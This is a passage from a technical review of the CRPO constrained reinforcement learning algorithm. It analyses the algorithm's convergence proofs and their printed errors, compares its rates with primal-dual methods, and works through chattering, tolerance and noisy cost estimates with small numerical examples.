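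In Acrobot the constraints probably compete with reward. Torque in the direction of the joint's motion adds energy to the arm, and the agent needs that energy to raise the tip. If positive torque acts anticlockwise, the cost on the second link penalizes pushing anticlockwise during an anticlockwise swing, which is one of the two ways to add energy at the joint. The other way, pushing clockwise during a clockwise swing, is not penalized.

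These experiments are too small to support broad conclusions. Both tasks have few state variables and only two or three actions, so the results are weak evidence about robots with many joints or learning from images. The only constrained baseline used the plain multiplier update. Xu and colleagues cite Stooke and colleagues' earlier paper on the PID controller but did not test that method. They present the main results as curves, without a table of final rewards and costs, so the size of CRPO's advantage is unclear. The abstract's statement that CRPO "can outperform" primal-dual baselines is fair for these two tasks and this baseline.

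The proofs concern discounted totals, but the limits in the experiments appear to apply to undiscounted sums over an episode. The slides plot returns on a scale up to 200, the largest undiscounted reward in Cartpole, whereas the largest possible return with a discount factor of 0.99 would be about 87. The switching rule works the same way with either total, but a policy can meet a limit on one and exceed the same limit on the other.

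### Later implementations and reruns

OmniSafe, a public library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes OnCRPO, a version of CRPO that adds one test to TRPO. If the average episode cost is at most the cost limit plus a tolerance, the update uses the reward, and otherwise it uses the negative of the cost. OmniSafe also has a version built on PPO. Both versions handle only one cost, test recorded episode costs instead of critic estimates, and have no code for N0, so a user who keeps the final network gets a policy that CRPO's guarantee does not cover. The benchmark tables in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* cover 20 algorithms but not OnCRPO. Independent results are mixed. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that its own method beat CRPO on both reward and cost in a navigation task, but not on both in a circling task. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues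 (2026) reimplemented CRPO and six other safe methods and trained each for 500 million steps with 10 seeds on eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels. CRPO's final policy had an average cost below the budget of 25 in 14 of the 24 cases, but in only three of the eight at the hardest level. PPO with a plain multiplier stayed below the budget in 23 cases, and PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier in 19. CRPO had the highest reward among the safe policies in three cases, compared with two for the plain multiplier, one for the PID version, and eight for a penalty method called P3O, the most of any method. The strict cutoff at 25 puts CRPO at some disadvantage, because any positive tolerance lets it take reward steps slightly above the budget, but the results still don't support the idea that switching is generally safer than using a multiplier.

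## What the CRPO proofs establish

Policy optimization is not convex, so the convex proof for switching does not apply directly to CRPO. Xu and colleagues keep the outline of that proof but measure the distance between policies with KL divergence. They prove one theorem for problems with finitely many states and another for neural networks.

### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 concerns a problem with |S| states and |A| actions, a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action, and natural-gradient updates. For a run of T updates, the step size is

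α = (1−γ)^1.5 / √(|S||A|T)

and the tolerance η is a constant multiple of

√(|S||A|) / ( (1−γ)^1.5 √T ).

Let π* be the best policy within budget, π_out the policy that CRPO draws from N0, and E the average over that draw. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward gap J_0(π*) − E[J_0(π_out)] and the violation E[J_i(π_out)] − d_i of every cost i are at most a constant multiple of the same expression. The user chooses δ, which allows for the chance that some critic is inaccurate.

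The reward gap and the constraint violation both shrink like 1/√T, the same rate as in the convex proof. The reward gap is measured against the best of all policies within budget, which rules out convergence to a poor local optimum. The bound holds from any starting policy, though a bad start increases the constant.

### KL divergence in place of squared distance

The convex proof follows the squared distance to the best point. The CRPO proof follows

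D_t = E[ KL( π*(·|s) ‖ π_t(·|s) ) ],

where the average is over the states that π* visits, with later visits discounted. These weights stay the same throughout training. D_t is zero when π_t matches π* in all of those states, and for a uniform starting policy D_0 is at most log|A|.

In the convex proof, convexity links the error at a point to the gradient there. The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, provides the link here:

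J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t) = E[ Q_0(s,a) − V_0(s) ] / (1−γ).

The states are drawn from those π* visits, and the actions are drawn from π*. Q_0 and V_0 are the value functions of the current policy π_t, and V_0(s) is its expected total reward from state s. The bracket is therefore the gain from taking one action from π* and then following π_t. The lemma is an exact equality for any two policies, so the proof does not need convexity.

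Taking logarithms of the natural-gradient rule for a reward step and averaging over the states and actions of π* gives, when the critic is exact,

D_t − D_{t+1} = α ( J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t) ) − (correction).

The correction is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, averaged over the same states. It is of order α², so it matters little when steps are small. A step on cost i gives the same equation with J_i(π_t) − J_i(π*) in place of the reward gap.

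In the two-action problem at θ = 5, the policy is 0.493 over budget but the cost curve is nearly flat. An ordinary gradient step with α = 0.1 therefore lowers θ by less than 0.001, while a natural-gradient step with the same α lowers it by 0.1. With the natural-gradient step, the KL divergence from the best policy, which takes each action half the time, falls from 1.8136 to 1.7643. This drop of 0.0493 equals 0.1 × 0.493 minus a correction of about 0.00003.

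Lemma 7 in the CRPO paper puts a bound on the correction and allows for critic error:

J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t) ≤ (D_t − D_{t+1})/α + 2αc²|S||A|/(1−γ)³ + 3(1+αc) e_t/(1−γ)².

Here c is the largest reward or cost in a single time step, and e_t is the critic's error, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all states and actions. For a cost step, the left-hand side becomes J_i(π_t) − J_i(π*).

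### The two cases

On a cost step the estimated cost exceeds d_i + η, while the best policy satisfies J_i(π*) ≤ d_i. The difference J_i(π_t) − J_i(π*) is therefore at least η, minus the critic's error. Adding up all T steps cancels every D_t between the first and the last, which leaves Lemma 8:

α Σ ( J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t) ) + αη · (number of cost steps) ≤ D_0 + 2α²c²|S||A|T/(1−γ)³ + (critic errors),

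where the sum runs over the policies in N0. With the prescribed α, the second term on the right equals 2c² whatever the value of T, and the critic errors contribute about 3. Call the whole right-hand side B. Lemma 9 requires a tolerance large enough that αηT ≥ 2B, and three conclusions follow:

- N0 cannot be empty, because T cost steps would make the left-hand side at least 2B.
- If the policies in N0 earn at least as much as π* on average, the reward claim already holds.
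- If they earn less, the sum over N0 is positive, so at most half of the steps are cost steps. N0 then holds at least T/2 policies, and their average reward gap is at most 2B/(αT), which is of order 1/√T.

The violation bound is easier to prove. Every policy in N0 had an estimated cost of at most d_i + η for each constraint i, so its true cost can exceed that threshold by at most the critic's error.

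CRPO may pick any violated cost because a step to reduce any such cost adds at least αη to the left-hand side, apart from critic error.

The proof does not assume that any policy has a cost strictly below the budget. Theorem 1 therefore still applies if the lowest achievable cost is 20 and the user sets the budget to exactly 20. The primal-dual analysis by Ding and colleagues does assume that such a policy exists (Slater's condition). CRPO avoids this condition by accepting costs up to d_i + η. A user who wants the true budget respected could lower the budget given to the algorithm by η plus the critic's error, but some policy must then meet this lower budget, so its cost must be strictly below the true one.

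### Errors in the printed proof

The printed violation bound has two gaps. First, it averages the critic errors over N0 and then replaces 1/|N0| with 2/T, which is valid only if N0 has at least T/2 members. N0 can be much smaller when its policies match or beat π* on average. Second, the proof adds up the error of the critic used for each update, so on a reward step it counts the reward critic's error, but the violation bound requires the cost critics' errors at those steps.

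An inequality earlier in the same appendix repairs both. It limits the error of a single critic at a single step to √((1−γ)|S||A|/T). If this holds for every cost critic at every step, each policy in N0 costs at most

d_i + η + √((1−γ)|S||A|/T),

however small N0 is. Requiring it of all the critics at once adds only a logarithmic factor to their training time. The repaired result is stronger than the printed theorem, because it covers each member of N0 separately instead of their average.

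The remaining slips affect constants. The proof of Lemma 8 changes a coefficient from 3 to 2 when it combines the critic errors, and the formula for the tolerance has c² where the argument needs 2c². If rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 and the step size is small, other terms in the tolerance are large enough to make up for both slips. The derivation of Lemma 7 also drops a factor of 1/(1−γ) when it substitutes the size of the parameter update. The lemma still holds for accurate critics, because Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, limits the correction divided by α to αc²/(8(1−γ)⁴). This is smaller than the printed term unless 1/(1−γ) exceeds 16|S||A|.

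### The constants in a small problem

The order notation in Theorem 1 hides large numbers. Theorem 3, in the appendix, gives the tolerance explicitly:

η = 2√(|S||A|) · (3 + D_0 + 3c + c²) / ( (1−γ)^1.5 √T ).

For a problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and a uniform starting policy, we calculate that D_0 is at most log 4 ≈ 1.39, the bracket is about 8.39, and η ≈ 5,304/√T.

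| Updates T | Tolerance η |
|---|---|
| 281,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 5.3 |
| 100 million | 0.53 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.1 |

The discounted total cost in this problem cannot exceed 1/(1−0.9) = 10. With a budget of 5 and a million updates, CRPO would take a cost step only if the cost exceeded 10.3, so it would never take one. It would only maximize reward, and the theorem would still hold. The bound on the reward gap is about 5.9 out of a possible 10. A worse initial policy increases the tolerance η further. If the policy initially gives the best action a probability of one in a million in every state, η for a million updates rises to about 13.

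Each policy update also requires about T temporal-difference updates per critic, ignoring logarithms and constants. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε^−2 policy updates and therefore ε^−4 samples. In the example, a tolerance of 0.1 requires roughly 8 × 10^18 samples.

Even that figure depends on the policy trying every action often enough for the critics to learn its value. Xu and colleagues assume that no policy's long-run distribution over states and actions is degenerate, but this still allows probabilities too small for a critic to learn from. Suppose an action's estimated value is 1 lower than its alternative's at every one of a million reward steps in the example. Its probability relative to the alternative falls by a factor of e^31.6, to about 2 × 10^−14. A critic that learns from the policy's own actions would then have no data on that action, but the proof needs an accurate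 estimate of its value if π* takes it.

Much of the pessimism about the number of updates comes from the way the proof limits the correction. With exact critics, we can use the Hoeffding bound instead and choose α to balance the two remaining terms. The same two-case argument then works with

η = c √(2 log|A|) / ( (1−γ)² √T ).

This bound is about 0.17 after a million updates, and it reaches 0.1 after 2.8 million updates instead of 2.8 billion. It no longer depends on the number of states. Ding and colleagues prove a rate for their primal-dual method that is also independent of the number of states and actions. So switching does not cause the factor √(|S||A|) in Theorem 1, although learning accurate critics still takes more experience in larger problems.

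### Theorem 2 and neural networks

In Theorem 2, a neural network with a single hidden layer of m units replaces the table of parameters. Its input is a feature vector for each state and action, and training changes only the weights into the hidden layer. The critics have the same design and initial weights, and a projection keeps their weights within a fixed distance of those initial weights.

As m grows, that distance covers more and more units, so each one barely moves. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, and the proof relies on this. Up to constants and a slowly growing logarithm, Theorem 2 limits both the reward gap and the violation to

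1/((1−γ)√T) + 1/((1−γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)).

The second term is a floor that more training does not lower. It reflects the remaining nonlinearity. The critic's squared error falls only as m^(−1/4), so the error itself falls as m^(−1/8), and halving the floor takes 2⁸ = 256 times the width. At γ = 0.9 the factor 1/(1−γ)^2.5 is about 316. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the floor is about 172 at a width of 128, which is the hidden-layer width in the Cartpole and Acrobot experiments. A floor of 1 would need a width of 10^20. With rewards between 0 and 1 the largest possible total is again 10, so the theorem guarantees little for networks of practical size.

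The first term of the printed bound also omits a factor of m. Theorem 2 sets the tolerance at order m/((1−γ)√T) plus the floor. CRPO accepts any policy up to that tolerance, so the proof cannot deliver a smaller violation bound. The detailed version in Appendix C, Theorem 4, keeps the factor m in both bounds. It enters because the squared length of the critic's weight vector grows with the width, which makes the second-order term larger. (Theorem 4 also prints a stray factor αT in the tolerance, which cancels in the derivation.)

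The omission matters because the floor vanishes only as m grows. Bringing the whole bound down to ε requires m of order ε^−8. With m that large, the number of updates required is of order ε^−2 under Theorem 2 as printed, but ε^−18 under Theorem 4. A smaller step size, of order 1/√(mT), would replace the factor m with √m and reduce the ε^−18 to ε^−10. We also calculated these exponents ourselves.

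The theorem rests on the following assumptions:

- *Spread-out features.* Under every policy, the probability that a feature vector lies close to any given plane through the origin must shrink in proportion to the distance. No problem with finitely many states and actions satisfies this, since some plane passes exactly through any single feature vector. Theorem 2 therefore does not contain Theorem 1 as a special case.
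- *Representable values.* For every policy, the true reward and cost values must belong to a certain class of infinitely wide networks.
- *Light-tailed noise.* Large errors must be very rare, both in the critic's gradient estimates and in the sampled cost estimates. Xu and colleagues note that the proof works without this, but the bound then depends much more strongly on δ.
- *Coverage.* Every policy must visit the states and actions that π* visits, and not too rarely. If π* spends 10% of its time in some region and the current policy 0.1%, that region alone contributes 0.1²/0.001 = 10 to a quantity that must stay below a fixed constant.

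The coverage assumption appears only in the appendix, with the phrase "without loss of generality", but it is a substantive restriction. A policy violates the assumption if it has learned to avoid altogether a region the best policy visits, or if it has almost stopped taking an action the best policy needs.

### Limits of the guarantee

Neither theorem covers the last policy, which CRPO never tests. For a single cost and exact critics, however, the tools of the proof give a partial result that Xu and colleagues do not state. One reward step can raise the total cost by at most αc²/(4(1−γ)⁴), which is about 0.008 in the example with a million updates, and a cost step never raises the cost it targets. So once a policy has passed the test, every later policy, including the last, exceeds the budget by at most η + 0.008. The bound is looser for larger steps, and the argument fails with a second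 cost because lowering one cost can raise another. It also does not bound the last policy's reward.

With the repaired violation bound, every candidate in N0 has a cost near budget, but the reward guarantee for the policy drawn from N0 holds only on average over the draw. An average gap of 0.1 is compatible with one candidate in ten falling short by 1. Keeping the candidate with the highest estimated reward avoids this dependence on the draw. Its true reward is at least the average over N0 minus twice the largest error in the reward estimates. This requires storing only one policy besides the current one.

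The proofs give no individual guarantee for policies outside N0, which can make up half of the run or more. How far these policies exceed the cost limits depends on the starting policy, the step size and how the costs interact.

The theorems also do not cover the optimizers people use with CRPO. Xu and colleagues say their result implies similar ones for TRPO. This claim is too strong for TRPO with a fixed KL limit, because each update adds a correction roughly as large as the KL divergence it produces. With a limit of 0.01, a thousand full-length updates add about 10 to a right-hand side that starts at 1.39 for a uniform policy with four actions, and the total grows in proportion to the number of updates. The theorem keeps the sum of corrections constant by shrinking α as 1/√T. A KL limit that shrinks like 1/T would be closer to the theorem's conditions.

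PPO and Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient separately, are further from what the proofs cover, because neither produces the exponential update that Lemma 7 depends on. They may work well with switching, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Rates compared with primal-dual methods

In 2021 Xu and colleagues claimed a theoretical advantage for CRPO over a natural-gradient primal-dual method that Ding and colleagues had published the year before. With function approximation (a policy or critic with fewer parameters than a full table), both methods closed the reward gap at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. The proven constraint violation fell as 1/√T for CRPO but only as T^(−1/4) for the primal-dual method. Reducing the violation term tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many updates with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the primal-dual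 method.

That advantage came from the analysis of the rival method. In their 2023 revision, Ding and colleagues call their earlier rate suboptimal and attribute it to how they had tracked the violation over time. Their new proof for the same algorithmic framework gives a rate of 1/√T for both errors, up to function approximation error. They also reduce the number of sampled episodes from order ε^−6 to ε^−4. Xu and colleagues had presented the faster fall in cost on Cartpole and Acrobot as support for their theoretical comparison. That experimental result still holds, but a difference in rates can no longer explain it.

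CRPO's violation bound still has an advantage in what it measures, because each policy CRPO could output has individually passed a constraint test. Ding and colleagues use an average over policies, in which costs below the limit can cancel out costs above it.

Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind CRPO, study the long-run average reward per time step instead of a discounted total in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*. Their algorithm's errors fall at about 1/√T, where T counts environment steps, not policy updates. This rate matches the known lower bound for the reward gap up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate for general policy classes in this setting was T^(−1/5).

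The proof assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that every policy eventually reaches every state. The 1/√T rate also requires the user to know the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. If the user doesn't know the mixing time, the rate becomes T^(−0.5+ε) for a small ε the user chooses, but only once T exceeds roughly the mixing time to the power 2/ε. With a mixing time of 10 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is roughly 10^20 steps.

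Lu and colleagues prove that a primal-dual method needs about ε^−3.5 policy-gradient evaluations for a guarantee on the last policy. A nested version, which nearly solves an unconstrained problem before each multiplier update, needs about ε^−2. With a fixed number K of policy updates per multiplier update, the method needs about ε^−(2 + 3/2^K), which is about ε^−2.4 for K = 3. These results allow several constraints and, unlike many earlier proofs for the last policy, do not assume that training starts in every state with positive probability.

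| Result | Needed for an error of ε, up to constants and logarithms | Policy covered |
|---|---|---|
| CRPO, Theorem 1 | ε^−2 updates, ε^−4 samples | random draw from N0 |
| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | ε^−2 updates, ε^−4 episodes | average over all policies |
| Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, known mixing time | ε^−2 environment steps | average over all policies |
| Lu and colleagues, primal-dual | ε^−3.5 gradient evaluations | last policy |
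| Lu and colleagues, nested | ε^−2 gradient evaluations | last policy |

The methods cannot be ranked by their exponents alone, because the rows use different units and cover different problems. An episode contains many samples, and the average-reward problem is not the discounted one. The first and fourth rows are the closest to a direct comparison, since both give the number of policy updates for a discounted problem with finitely many states. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, CRPO's guarantee for a randomly drawn policy requires 10,000 updates, while the primal-dual guarantee for the last policy requires 10 million.

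## Behaviour at the budget: chattering, tolerance and noisy cost estimates

When a constraint limits the reward, a successful run of CRPO spends much of its time near the switching point, the estimated cost above which it takes cost steps instead of reward steps. Reward steps push the estimated cost above that point and cost steps bring it back down, so the run keeps alternating between the two. Our own small example shows that this chattering occurs even when every gradient and cost estimate is exact.

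### A two-parameter example

The problem is to maximize −½((x − 3)² + y²) subject to x ≤ 1. The parameter x is also the expected cost, so the budget is 1 and the best point is x = 1, y = 0. The reward gradient is (3 − x, −y) and the cost gradient is (1, 0). Reward and cost steps both use a step size of 0.1, and the tolerance is 0.

At x = 1.0 the test passes, and a reward step moves x to 1.0 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. Two cost steps then bring it back through 1.1 to 1.0, and the cycle repeats. Runs that start elsewhere end up in the same cycle.

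The cycle has two cost steps for every reward step, which matches the problem's Lagrange multiplier of 2, the value of λ that solves 3 − x − λ = 0 at x = 1. Two of the three points in the cycle are over budget, so if training stops at an arbitrary step, the last policy has a two in three chance of violating the constraint. The cycle adds only points with x = 1.0 to N0, which is a good reason for CRPO to draw its output from that set.

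Chattering also slows progress on parameters that do not affect cost. Only reward steps move y, and each one multiplies it by 0.9. Thirty steps contain ten reward steps, which shrink y to 0.35 of its starting value, whereas thirty reward steps would have shrunk it to 0.04.

| Step size (reward, cost) | Cycle of x | Overshoot | y after 30 steps, relative to its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
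| 0.05, 0.05 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.05 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.05, 0.1 | 1.0, 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 1.0, 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

Halving both step sizes halves the overshoot but slows y. Doubling only the cost step frees more updates for reward but leaves the overshoot at 0.2, because the overshoot comes from the reward step. Most switching methods use one step size for both reward and cost updates. *humancompatible.train* (2025) describes a software library for constrained training that lets the user set the two separately.

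The slowdown in y also occurs without switching. A multiplier method that already has the right value λ = 2 and divides its gradient by 1 + λ, as many implementations do, leaves y at 0.36 of its starting value after 30 steps.

### The implied multiplier

The match between step counts and the multiplier does not depend on convexity. Near the switching point, a small reward step with step size α changes the cost J_1 by about α g_r·∇J_1, where g_r is the reward gradient. A cost step lowers J_1 by about α‖∇J_1‖². If the policy stays near the switching point for many updates, the rises and falls must roughly cancel, which gives

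(cost steps) / (reward steps) ≈ λ = g_r·∇J_1 / ‖∇J_1‖².

At the optimum, g_r equals the Lagrange multiplier times ∇J_1, so the ratio equals the multiplier. Elsewhere along the boundary, λ is the weight that cancels the part of the reward gradient pointing over the budget. The average update is then

α (g_r − λ∇J_1) / (1 + λ),

which runs along the boundary in the direction that raises reward. If g_r·∇J_1 is zero or negative, a reward step does not raise cost to first order and there is nothing to cancel. Sustained chattering with one cost and exact estimates therefore requires gradient conflict, an angle above 90° between the reward gradient and the cost-reducing gradient.

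The formula assumes plain gradient steps with one step size. TRPO instead makes every full update about the same length in KL divergence. A reward step of length ℓ then raises the cost by ℓ‖∇J_1‖cos φ, where φ is the angle between g_r and ∇J_1, and a cost step lowers it by ℓ‖∇J_1‖. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps is therefore cos φ. At the optimum the two gradients are parallel, so the ratio is 1 and about half the steps are cost steps, whatever the multiplier is.

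The share of cost steps in a TRPO run therefore does not measure how much the constraint reduces reward. To recover the multiplier, each step must be weighted by its step size, which is its length divided by the length of its gradient. With steps of length 0.1 in the example, a reward step near the optimum has a step size of 0.05 and a cost step has a step size of 0.1. Equal numbers of reward and cost steps then give 0.1/0.05 = 2, the correct multiplier. The same calculation holds for natural-gradient steps when the Fisher matrix is used to measure lengths and angles.

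### What the tolerance does

CRPO switches to cost steps when the estimated cost rises above d + η and back to reward steps when it falls to the same threshold, so the tolerance moves the switching point but does not create a second one. With η = 0.5 in the example, x chatters around 1.5 instead of 1. The reward is higher only because the policy is over budget, and the ratio of steps falls to about 1.5, the multiplier for a budget of 1.5.

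A thermostat might prevent rapid switching by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. A CRPO variant with a similar gap would start cost steps when the cost rose above d + η and continue until it fell to d. In the example with η = 0.5, this variant settles into rounds of three or four reward steps followed by six or seven cost steps, with x moving between about 0.9 and 1.65. It averages 1.8 cost steps per reward step, which lies between the multipliers for budgets of 1 and 1.5. The run switches less often but strays further from the budget, so a gap is not an obvious improvement.

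In the theory, η shrinks as 1/√T with the planned number of updates T, so longer runs have a tighter limit. Xu and colleagues used a fixed η of 0.5 in their experiments. With a fixed tolerance, more training brings the policy closer to the solution for a budget of d + 0.5, not d. The extra 0.5 is 1% of the limit in Acrobot, where both limits are 50, and 5% of the pole-angle limit in Cartpole, which is 10. The tolerance can also vary during a run. The switching method in *humancompatible.train* takes a sequence of tolerances, one per iteration, so a user can start with a loose tolerance and tighten it later.

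Xu and colleagues say that CRPO is robust to the choice of the tolerance η. They ran Acrobot with tolerances of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 and describe the learning curves as almost the same. This is surprising, because a tolerance of 10 raises the switching point from 50 to 60. If reward steps increase a cost until the switch stops them, that cost should settle near 60 with η = 10 and near 50.5 with η = 0.5. The gap may look small on the plot, or TRPO's cost steps may be large enough to bring the cost well below either threshold. The best policies found in Acrobot may also have costs that stay below the limits, in which case the sweep hardly tested the tolerance.

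Even if the result is correct, one task with two equal limits is weak evidence for robustness. The same tolerance of 10 would double the limit on pole angle in Cartpole. The sweep also omits values below 0.5, so it doesn't show whether training still works for users who care about the exact budget.

A user who lowers the budget by η plus the critic's error, as described earlier, still has to allow for overshoot. In the example with η = 0, a reward step from x lands at 0.9x + 0.3, so a budget of 0.77 keeps x below 1 once it has first fallen to 0.77 or less. This margin of 0.23 reduces the best attainable reward by 0.49, close to the multiplier times the margin, 2 × 0.23 = 0.46. A given margin therefore sacrifices more reward when the multiplier is larger.

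### Weights that vary with the violation

Moving the threshold does not stop the alternation, but replacing it with a gradual transition can. Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025), in *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, call this soft switching. Written for a reward and a cost, their update is

θ ← θ + α [ (1 − σ) g_r − σ∇J_1 ],

σ = min( 1, max( 0, 1 + β(J_1 − d − η) ) ).

The weight σ on the cost gradient is 0 while the cost is at least 1/β below d + η. It then rises linearly to 1 at d + η, so every update inside this band blends the reward and cost gradients. As β grows, the band narrows and the method approaches hard switching.

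With β = 2 and η = 0 in the running example, the band runs from 0.5 to 1, and the iterates settle at x = 0.84. The weights there satisfy σ/(1 − σ) = 2.16, which is the multiplier for a budget of 0.84. Soft switching balances the gradients by weighting them in every step, whereas hard switching does so by how often it takes each kind of step.

A drawback is that the resting point's place within the band depends on the multiplier, which the user does not know in advance. The band also needs a minimum width, which to first order is half the sum of the rise in cost from a full reward step and the fall in cost from a full cost step. In the example, that is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. With a band of 0.05, x starts to alternate again.

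For convex functions with bounded gradients, Upadhyay and colleagues prove that soft switching reaches an error of ε in both objective and constraint after on the order of 1/ε² steps. Hard switching has the same rate, but for a fixed number of steps the error bound for soft switching is twice as large. The proof uses β = 2/ε, so the band covers only the upper half of the tolerance. In the worst case the theorem allows, the band's width equals the minimum calculated above. The algorithm outputs a weighted average of the points, with less weight on those closer to the tolerance.

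They therefore argue for soft switching on other grounds. For smooth convex functions without constraints, gradient descent needs only about 1/ε steps, but their bound for hard switching stays at 1/ε². They argue, without a full proof, that this slower rate is inherent in the method because the update direction jumps at the switching point. In the limit of very small steps, hard switching in the running example has no ordinary solution at x = 1, because the reward gradient pushes x up there and the cost gradient pushes it down just above 1. Smoothing the jump restores a solution, but the smoothed direction can still circle around the optimum, more strongly as β grows.

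They tested this on random convex quadratic functions of ten variables with exact gradients. Oscillation grew with β, as predicted. With the best constant step size for each method, soft switching converged faster and more smoothly than hard switching, which needed smaller steps to avoid large oscillations. These runs used β = 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, for which the theorem would require β = 2,000, so the good results came from a much wider band than the proof covers. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work, although PCRPO, a 2024 method, had already blended the two gradients in a slack band around the budget.

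*First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) applies smooth weights across the machines that train a common model, giving more weight to those with the worst violations. Despite the word "softmax" in its title, the method still uses a hard threshold to choose between an objective step and a constraint step.

### Noise in the cost estimate

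The discussion so far assumes that the algorithm uses the exact cost. With a noisy estimate, it sometimes takes the wrong step. If the errors are roughly normal and the true cost is one standard error below the switching point, about 16% of tests trigger a cost step when a reward step was due. The chance is 2% at two standard errors below and 50% at the switching point.

Mistakes in the other direction let over-budget policies into N0. In the example with a standard error of 0.1, a policy at x = 1.1 passes the test 16% of the time. When it passes, it joins N0, and the next reward step takes it to 1.29. Because passing requires a low estimate, N0 tends to contain policies whose cost the algorithm underestimated. Running fresh episodes with the chosen policy before using it would reveal the underestimate.

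Extra constraints cause more false alarms. If each cost is one standard error below its switching point and the errors are independent, 29% of tests trigger an unnecessary cost step when there are two costs, and 58% do when there are five.

Safe reinforcement learning tasks are noisy enough for errors in the cost estimate to matter. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, evaluated five trained policies per method for 100 episodes each. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the baseline CVPO had an average episode cost of 24.9 and a standard deviation of 25.3. Part of that spread comes from differences between the five policies. If a single policy varied as much, a batch of 20 episodes would give a standard error of 5.7, more than ten times CRPO's tolerance of 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 2,560 episodes, or 2.6 million environment steps, each time the constraint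 is checked.

Critics can reduce this variance by pooling experience across many states, but they introduce bias, which a larger batch does not remove. If a critic underestimates cost by 3, cost steps begin at a true cost of d + η + 3. Liu and colleagues describe the same shift in their own method and correct for it by subtracting the difference between the critic's average estimate and the average cost of recent episodes. They call this correction a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time.

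Critic error can also come from delay, because a critic that has had few updates since the policy changed still partly reflects the previous policy. If the test in the running example uses the cost from one update earlier, the run takes two reward steps followed by four cost steps, and x swings between 0.89 and 1.29. There are still two cost steps per reward step, but the delay doubles the range of x from 0.2 to 0.4. So the immediate response that Xu and colleagues claim for CRPO also depends on how quickly its critics learn.

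### Averaging the estimate over time

An algorithm can combine small batches from many updates instead of collecting a large batch for every test. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studies this for federated learning, in which many machines train one model without pooling their data. Only some machines take part in each round, so the estimate of the constraint is noisy even if each machine evaluates its own share exactly.

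They compare three estimates for the switching test. Let Ĝ_k be the estimate from the current round's batch.

- *Direct switching* uses Ĝ_k alone.
- *Momentum* uses a running average, Z_k = (1 − a) Z_{k−1} + a Ĝ_k, where a is a small weight.
- *STORM* also corrects for the model's movement since the last round. It evaluates the current batch on both the old and the new model and adds the difference to the old average before updating it.

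For convex problems with a fixed batch size, the error bound for direct switching after K rounds is about K^(−1/2) + √V, where V is the variance of the estimate. The √V term does not shrink with more training. The bound falls as K^(−1/4) with momentum and as K^(−1/3) with STORM, up to logarithms, and neither bound has a constant noise term.

This gain requires slower learning. After 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the three bounds are 0.01 + √V, 0.1 and 0.046, so direct switching has the best bound until √V exceeds about 0.036. Momentum averages over roughly 100 rounds, so its estimate lags behind the model. To limit this lag, the proof uses steps a tenth as long as those for direct switching. CRPO was appealing because it keeps no memory of past violations. An averaged test restores some memory, but it averages the measured cost rather than adding up violations as a multiplier does.

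Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments show that noise can cause errors in either direction. In a medical classification task, six of 20 machines took part in each round, and each used a single sample for the test. Direct switching failed to meet the constraint in the rounds available, while the two averaged versions met it. In a fairness task, direct switching was too cautious, possibly because the constraint limits the absolute difference between two groups and noise tends to inflate an absolute value. If the true difference is zero, the average estimate of its absolute value is about 0.8 standard errors.

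They also tested constrained reinforcement learning and report that averaging improved the balance between objective and constraint. Their proofs require a convex constraint, so the proofs do not extend to a CMDP with a neural-network policy. STORM is harder to apply to policies because the current policy generates the episodes. Evaluating the previous policy on those episodes requires reweighting by the ratio of action probabilities, which adds noise.

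### How serious is the oscillation?

Xu and colleagues report that CRPO's costs tracked their limits almost exactly in Cartpole and Acrobot, while the 2025 soft-switching paper by Upadhyay and colleagues reports marked oscillation under hard switching. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues plotted averages over ten training runs, whereas the soft-switching paper plotted the algorithm's successive iterates on a single problem.

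Averaging over runs can hide chattering. If ten copies of the running example are at random points in the cycle, their average x is about 1.1 and typically varies by only 0.03, while x in each run swings by 0.2. A smooth average curve near the limit is good evidence about average cost, but it does not show that each policy stayed near the limit.

Multiplier methods also oscillate at the budget, but in a different pattern. Suppose a primal-dual method starts the running example at x = 1 with λ = 0 and both step sizes at 0.1. By step 12, x has risen to 2.16, which is 1.16 over budget, and it stays over budget until step 35. It then falls to 0.77, and the swings shrink until x converges to 1. Switching limits the first violation to 0.2 but never converges. The multiplier method's convergence depends on the curvature of the reward, and without that curvature, as in the earlier problem with one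 risky and one safe action, the plain method can keep oscillating.

Recent work on multipliers starts from this oscillation. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute it to the delay in the multiplier and add a correction that acts only over budget. Their effective multiplier is

λ + a · max(0, J_1 − d) / ‖∇J_1‖²,

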